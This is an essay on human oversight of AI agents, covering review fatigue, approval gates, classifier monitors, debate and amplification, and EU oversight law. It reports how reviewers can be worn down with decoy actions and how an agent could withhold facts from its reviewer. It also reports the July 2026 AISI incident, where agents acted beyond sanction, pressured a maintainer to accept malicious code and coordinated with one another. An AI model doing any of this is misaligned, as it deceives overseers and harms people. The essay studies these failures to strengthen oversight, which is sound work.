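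Krueger also expects the gap to be enormous in AI research. Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect computer chips to pile up and progress to jump when it ends. Krueger replies that a much bigger jump, which he calls the "human out of the loop overhang", is coming anyway. A research organisation takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, whereas a system that fed its results straight back into itself might take milliseconds. A week is about 600 million milliseconds, so a laboratory that waited for people to discuss its results would give up a great deal of speed.

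In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) attribute the same pressure to the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer tasks are cheap to automate but may be too expensive to verify, so a company can profit from using the output unchecked. Their theoretical model explains why companies might drop review but doesn't measure how often they do.

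### Too fast to check

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, doubts the value of a human in the loop for a different reason. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank CNAS, he concludes that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit" for new military technologies. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he says that designers can't rely on the human as much as they would like. The article explains that most commanders no longer see the battle themselves, but see data from radar, sonar and satellites that computers have combined. If software wrongly attributes a North Korean cyberattack to Russia, the person who decides whether to retaliate will be considering the wrong country.

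During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as hostile, and the operator did not override it in time. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died as a result.

In Christiano's model, human review may work well but costs too much. Danzig worries that it doesn't work even when a military pays for it. Making review cheaper wouldn't help a commander who has three seconds to decide and information only from the machine. Danzig wants designers to build in safeguards from the start. He also wants the United States to work with its opponents to reduce accidents, because rivals soon copy any new weapon and may be less careful with it.

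### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

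The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half.

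The shares of pull requests that people reviewed and commented on fell, but the total grew substantially. Together, the figures suggest that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little. But harm may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems.

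The case supports part of the argument from competition. When the company produced code faster, review became the bottleneck, and software took over much of the reviewing. But the AI's work didn't become cheaper. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The immediate pressure came from a manager's target for the number of merged changes, which took no account of how well they had been checked. The study can't show whether the company gained on its rivals by reviewing less.

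The company had no limits on its AI budget and many new projects, so its gains were probably larger than most companies could expect. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

### A budget for attention

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. Without a limit, false alarms alone can use up all the reviewers' available attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

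A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates how too many referrals could reduce safety. An automated guard scored 125 proposed actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but her reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Referring 64% of the actions gave the best result, but 42% of the dangerous ones still got through, partly because the test used deliberately difficult cases.

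An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard referred 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh and the attack didn't begin to work until after about 100 harmless actions. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody has measured for people who review agents' actions. They are a reason to limit referrals, but don't show what the limit should be.

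### Limits within which the system acts freely

People can save attention by setting limits within which an AI system can act freely, called a safety envelope, instead of reviewing its actions. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that human review of each decision often defeats the purpose of using AI, since people want it partly for its speed.

For some systems, designers can prove that the limits are safe. A self-driving car might have to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop safely even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars obey rules of this kind, they will never collide, whatever else their software does. But such a proof requires a full understanding of how the system and its surroundings behave. Financial exchanges use a cruder limit, a circuit breaker that halts trading when a price moves too far.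 It requires no theory of why the price moved, so it offers a much weaker guarantee.

Manheim proposes a compromise in which the limits change with the circumstances. Automated tools monitor for unusual behaviour, and people adjust the limits at their own speed. His example is a system that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from new data. An opponent could run propaganda accounts that train it to ban innocent users as well. A statistical test would detect the sudden change in the accounts' behaviour. The system could then stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until someone had investigated. Separate rules might require human review before it suspends certain kinds of account.

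For the server agent, an envelope might add a limit of ten deletions a night to the manager's rule against deletions without a backup. The backup rule would have helped only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Because the agent deleted just one database, a test for unusual activity would probably have missed it. An opponent who changed the propaganda gradually might also escape notice. Manheim knew of no such system when he wrote, and he presented the idea as a stopgap that might make systems somewhat safer. One advantage is that a regulator or an industry group could set the limits instead of the company, which is under pressure to loosen them.

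### Approval with proof of understanding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would keep the approval gate but use it only for important decisions. In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he describes a future in which AI outperforms people at nearly every job and companies run by AI operate much faster than those run by humans. He proposes a "leash", enforced by the AI itself, that would require it to ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee.

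The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK". The AI might first need to teach her the background, and perhaps quiz her on it. Schulman thinks developers could start on this now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password also protects its user against fraud.

A quiz would make it much harder to approve a request without reading it. But it would test whether the engineer had understood the AI's explanation, which might be wrong or incomplete. If the server agent had no information about the tax return, she could answer every question correctly and still approve the deletion. A question from someone outside the exchange, such as "Who opened this database in the past two years?", would be a better test. The proposal also relies on the AI to identify which actions are consequential, and switching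 off the backups at step 140 may not have looked consequential.

Understanding an action before approving it also takes time. If each lesson and quiz took twenty minutes, an engineer could approve at most 24 actions in an eight-hour day. That might be enough for dismissals and large payments, but not for every irreversible command on a busy server.

Schulman calls his own idea "deeply flawed" and expects a lot of pressure to abandon it because it would slow things down. But he thinks the most serious problem would be pressure on regulators to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. He mentions the New York subway, where trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Every occupation would have a reason to get its own tasks classified as consequential, and society could lose many of the benefits of AI. Pressure from companies could therefore make the list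 of consequential actions too short, while workers could push for one that is too long.

### Predicting what the reviewer would say

A system could also act on a prediction of the engineer's answer and ask her only rarely. In a scheme called the human in the counterfactual loop, each time the system needs a decision, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If it does, the system sends the case and its relevant context to the engineer. Whether or not it consults her, it acts on its prediction of what she would say if the coin came up heads. Her real answer can arrive days later and provides a check on the prediction. The system must not be able to tell how the coin will land, or it could predict carefully only when someone was going to check.

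A probability of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so a system that made ten million decisions a day would consult people about 100 times a day. Each consultation could be thorough, because even if an expert spent a whole day on it, at a cost of €500, the average cost would be half a cent per decision. In the earlier example, where the machine's work cost €0.05 and a review cost €0.50, this would shrink the gap from elevenfold to 10%, a size Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling. The reviewer could even be a panel or, in principle, a whole electorate, because nobody has to wait for the answer.

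A single server agent taking 212 steps a night would consult someone about once every 470 nights, which is far too rarely. Thousands of similar agents could share the same reviewers, or the company could ask much more often. A weak system would need many more real answers before it could predict reviewers' answers well, while one that already modelled people well would need few. Either way, reviewers need enough cases to stay in practice.

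Predictions of human approval are hardest to test on harmful actions, because these are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 100 random consultations a day will include a harmful action about once every ten days. A system that always predicted approval would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every harmful action. The company could raise the chance of consultation for suspicious cases, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

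An accurate prediction of a reviewer's decision will also repeat the reviewer's mistakes, such as the testers' approvals of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The system should therefore learn from the decisions of people who had time to investigate. But even they would need the right context, and the system selects what context they receive.

The scheme also can't provide a weapons officer's consent, because correctly predicting that she would have agreed doesn't authorise anything. By Baum and Laux's test, no human is in the loop for the other 99,999 decisions.

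### An automated first reviewer

An automated reviewer judges actions itself and refers some to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. The coding agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the developer can check and undo those changes later. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to a classifier.

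The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the slower check let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had flagged. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

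The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command, as it might persuade a person who judges an explanation by its fluency. Withholding the results also protects the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. But the classifier has less information as a result. It would probably block the deletion of the finance team's database, because an instruction to keep costs down doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion, but it would not receive the log entry that showed the finance team's login.

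In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt and doesn't interrupt anyone. But this rule refers cases to people based on how many blocks the agent has hit, not on how hard the cases are. A dangerous action that the classifier allows never reaches a person.

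A company could instead send every blocked action to a reviewer. In the earlier illustration of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a classifier with the error rates above would block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. The reviewer would have 48 actions to read instead of 10,000, and one in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000, so she would find it much easier to stay alert. But however careful she was, she couldn't catch the one or two harmful actions that the classifier had allowed.

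Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. The company can test for this by comparing the mistakes the agent and the classifier make on the same tasks, and by having a person review a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

### Reading the riskiest cases twice

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that used AI to decide how much human attention each case received. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programme. In the AI-supported method, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk cases the software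 also marked suspicious areas. People always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly did so, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

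In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 made without it. The distribution of cancers in the AI group explains why a single reading was enough for most women.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
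| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists could have saved another 30,000 readings by skipping everyone with a score of 7 or less, but would have missed up to six cancers. In the trial, at least one human still read every mammogram, so the results support reducing human review but not removing it.

Lång and colleagues deliberately used the software's influence on the radiologists, expecting a high score to make a radiologist look harder and a low one to discourage her from raising a false alarm. They found no sign of harm from this, but warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software. The trial used one hospital's radiologists, most of them experienced, and one AI system. It also combined the risk scores with the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. Lund University's *AI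 support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method.

Screening is unusually well suited to this approach. Radiologists look for the same disease in similar images, and within about two years the cancer registry shows which cases they missed. A company with a server agent has no comparable record of harmful deletions, and it may not find out that a risk score was wrong until somebody needs the deleted data.

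Allocating review also requires considering how much an error would cost, as well as how likely it is. Suppose a payment has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost €200, while a deletion has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost €100,000. Assume, as before, that the reviewer catches 66% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones, that a wrong refusal costs €100, and that a review costs €0.50. Reviewing the payment then saves about €24 on average, and reviewing the deletion saves about €326. The company should review the deletion first, although the payment is 40 times as likely to be wrong.

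*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a related idea: sending people the cases where their answer is most likely to improve the final decision. A reviewer's answer can't improve the decision if the company would take the same action whatever she said, however uncertain the machine is. With enough capacity to review between 5% and 50% of cases, this method did better than simpler ones under some assumptions about the value of each outcome, but had no consistent advantage under others.

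All of these methods take away the routine cases that beginners learn from, which adds to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the Swedish trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone, so beginners could not read 92% of the examinations in the AI group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for humans, which would make the system slightly less efficient but keep their skills in use.

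## Overseeing a system that knows more or resists

Companies usually assume that a reviewer who studies an AI system's proposal can tell whether it is good, and that the system has no stake in her decision. Both assumptions hold for most ordinary automation. For example, a radiologist can recognise a tumour that the software missed, and the software does nothing to change her mind. But some AI systems know more than the person checking them, and some have a reason to influence her because they need her approval to finish a task.

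### How an attentive overseer can fail

Suppose the server agent proposes to replace the company's encryption software with a faster design of its own. The engineer has a week to review it, no other work and full authority to refuse. She reads every line, runs every test she can think of, and approves the design, but it has a mathematical weakness that only a few specialists could find. The company learns almost nothing from her approval that it couldn't have learned from the agent's past record. Of the four requirements for an effective overseer, she lacks only epistemic access, and a more detailed request wouldn't give it to her. She could refuse everything she can't fully judge, but then the company would lose much of the benefit of a system that knows more than she does.

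*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists several reasons people can't judge some answers. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions require more computation than anyone could do. An advanced system may also give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that aren't obvious. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly.

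Now suppose the agent proposes the deletion from the earlier example, which the engineer could easily judge if she had the facts. The agent has found the finance team's login from last spring. When she asks whether anyone uses the database, it truthfully answers that no program has read it for ninety days, but doesn't mention the login. She is alert, unhurried and willing to refuse, but the agent has chosen which facts she sees. It doesn't need to be hostile to do this, because her approval helps it complete its task. Training that rewards approvals, including those from worn-down reviewers, could strengthen the tendency to withhold facts.

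People can mislead a judge in the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in which a human adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

A clearer explanation might help the engineer with the encryption design, but if the agent has reason to influence her, a more persuasive explanation could make matters worse. The hardest case is when only the agent understands the design and it also benefits from her approval. Schulman's test of understanding wouldn't help there, since it relies on the agent's own explanation.

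### Oversight needs cooperation

Christiano argues that every form of oversight requires the overseen system to "go along with it". For an approval gate to work, the agent has to describe the action accurately, the message has to reach the engineer, she has to understand the situation, and the software has to act on her answer. A flexible, autonomous system trying to bypass her would have many opportunities. Developers must therefore either make bypassing her impossible or ensure that the system has no motivation to try. Christiano thinks the second is more likely to succeed.

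If he is right, a human check can add to a system's good dispositions but can't replace them. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 66% let through 3.4 of an agent's 10 harmful actions. Suppose a worse agent proposes 100 harmful actions and influences the reviewer so that her catch rate falls to 33%. Then 67 get through. This agent proposes ten times as many harmful actions but does about twenty times as much harm, because its bad dispositions also weaken the check.

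However, the claim applies only to systems that can affect their own oversight or tailor what they tell the overseer. The software in the Swedish mammography trial had no dispositions towards the radiologists and no way to stop them from reading the image, so they could check its work without its cooperation.

A company can make an agent more like the mammography software by taking away its permissions. If the server agent can't delete anything and can only file requests, the engineer's refusal is final. But the agent writes the requests, so it can still influence her. The company could limit the agent to a yes-or-no recommendation, though she would then learn much less from it.

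Cooperating with oversight is also much easier for a system than being fully aligned. An agent that badly misjudges what the company values might still be fairly safe to use if it reports accurately and accepts refusals, because the engineer could correct the other mistakes she recognises. This is a good reason to keep a human check even though it depends on the agent's cooperation.

### The July 2026 incident

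In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and pressed the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident.

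The refusal is evidence for human review. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI concluded that its deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. But the maintainer didn't need to know the agent's goals. The code couldn't enter the project without the maintainer's consent, so doing nothing was safe, and anyone could examine the code, whatever the agent wrote about it.

A student with no part in the test had warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters. When the agent disputed his warning, he began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with an AI model's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. His attentiveness and good intentions hadn't protected him from pressure, but he could check the code without relying on the agent's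 account.

The institute's own oversight worked less well. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and no one was monitoring the agents' behaviour as the test ran. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

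A single refusal is also weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch such code. An agent that keeps trying needs only one reviewer to accept the code. If every reviewer independently refused malicious code 90% of the time, an agent that approached ten of them would still succeed about 65% of the time.

An overseer may not be able to learn an agent's intentions by questioning it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. But with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

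When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. They found even this concerning, though it suggests a clear prohibition had far more effect than information about the harm. Most of the other models they tested also attacked at times after stating that the attack would hurt someone. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell whether the models' dispositions had improved. An overseer who asks an agent whether its plan is harmful may therefore get a correct answer that doesn't predict what the agent will do.

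*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Debate

The main response to these difficulties is to give the overseer AI help. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system.

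In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. Irving and Askell give the example of someone choosing a holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every possible argument, because if a skilled debater's strongest objection fails, its other objections would probably fail too.

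Debate could help with both of the engineer's problems. An opponent of the server agent would have a reason to mention the finance team's login, because that would help it win. It might also point to the one faulty step in the encryption design, which she may be able to check even if she couldn't have found it herself. But debate works only if the most convincing argument is usually the true one. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would lead a judge above a certain ability to answers she couldn't have reached alone, but that a weaker judge would reward arguments that exploit her biases.

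The largest recent experiment gives debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five versions of the task with 507 people in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and then answered the debated question. A single AI adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time, didn't help. Accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after it.

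After a debate, more than four in ten judges were still wrong, compared with the half who would be wrong by guessing. Pooling several people's answers and weighting them by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate didn't help. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up about a quarter of the sample. An organisation could let confident judges decide and refer the remaining cases to a specialist.

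*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people were more accurate after a debate than the human judges, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Without assigned beliefs, all five larger models were right at least 84% of the time before reading a debate. Debate may help people more than it helps these models, but people aren't necessarily more accurate judges.

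### When the overseer knows the system's answer

In practice, an overseer often knows which answer the system prefers and that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 192 people and an older OpenAI model. Each person answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model, which they knew was right most of the time. They were right 71% of the time and the model alone 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

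The model's initial answer was wrong for exactly one of each person's four questions, so there were 192 errors to catch. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Being sceptical helped participants catch some errors, but the overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong on which the model had been right, more than the 72 they corrected.

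Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These results may get worse as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, tested oversight in four games. For a given gap in skill between overseer and system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

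### Amplification and complementary reviewers

Amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones. The engineer might ask one AI assistant whether a function could reveal the encryption key, ask another whether the random numbers are really random, and combine their answers. Developers train a new model to reproduce the combined result, give her copies of that model as assistants, and repeat the process with harder questions. In a related method, recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models. Amplification relies on problems with the whole being visible in its parts, but a reviewer who checked each of the server agent's steps separately might approve them all without seeing the danger.

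Another approach divides the review between humans and AI according to what each does well. An AI could check thousands of lines of code for known faults while an engineer considers whether the company needs the change. If the two tend to make different mistakes, they can catch more problems together than either would alone.

Pairing a person with an AI doesn't achieve this by itself. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. In an earlier experiment, people assisted by a model outperformed both the model and unassisted people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model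 didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, but an engineer may keep it for facts that nobody has written down, such as what the finance team does every spring.

Predicting reviewers' judgements, as in the counterfactual loop, doesn't remove the need for real reviewers either. A system with a reason to influence its overseer could predict well during testing and behave differently in use.

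AI assistants also have to cooperate with oversight. Two debaters would be of little use if they worked together to mislead the judge, so developers set up the contest to let one win only if the other loses. During the July incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. Those agents shared a goal, while debaters are meant to have opposing ones.

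Training through debate has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models trained this way gamed their rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback, and another in which debaters learned to exploit a weak AI judge.

The student examined the malicious code with help from Claude, an AI model from the same company as the agent that had submitted it. Unlike the agent, his assistant had no task that depended on getting the code accepted, and he could compare its assessment with what happened when he ran the code.

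## Human oversight as a legal duty

A company can usually decide whether an engineer must approve its server agent's deletions. Companies that use AI to rank job applicants and public offices that use it to assess benefit claims have less freedom, because many legislators now require human oversight of such decisions. Two European Union laws are the best-known examples. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions made without human involvement.

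### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

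According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

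- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

This list mostly covers two of the things that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs, causal power and epistemic access. It covers self-control less and omits fitting intentions, so a provider could satisfy all five points even if the deployer paid its overseers a bonus for approving quickly.

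Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, which a human on the loop can do. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for police, border control, migration or asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

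The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and, for the listed purposes, tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

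The AI Act's reference to automation bias turns a finding from psychology into a legal requirement. The requirement is odd because the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, although the deployer sets their workload and targets. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. A provider might claim to have met it by displaying a warning, and an overseer can be aware of the bias and still defer to the machine.

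These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

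The same regulation weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still state their case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

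*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that a literal reading of "solely" lets an organisation escape the restriction by adding any nominal human involvement. A benefits claimant could then lose the right to demand human intervention because a clerk had clicked "confirm".

Regulators have tried to close the loophole. Green quotes European data protection authorities as wanting human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator as saying that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human only rubber-stamps it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. So an organisation can't safely assume that a human signature is enough, and it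 may not know how much more human involvement the law requires.

### Green's survey

Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They consist of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, mostly modelled on the GDPR. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the official must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying too much on the algorithm.

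He argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many controversial systems, because a human already makes the final decision in areas such as criminal sentencing. A right to human review after the decision helps only those who know about it and can afford to pursue it, and by then they may already have lost their income.

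Giving officials discretion doesn't reliably help either. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. American judges, by contrast, often override risk assessment tools, but they tend to do so by detaining defendants the tools recommended releasing. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

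On "meaningful" oversight, Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at finding its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output.

This evidence shows that legislators can't take effective oversight for granted, but not that oversight never works. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. A higher detention rate also doesn't by itself prove bad judgement, because a judge may properly consider things the score leaves out. The different treatment of defendants with the same score is harder to defend.

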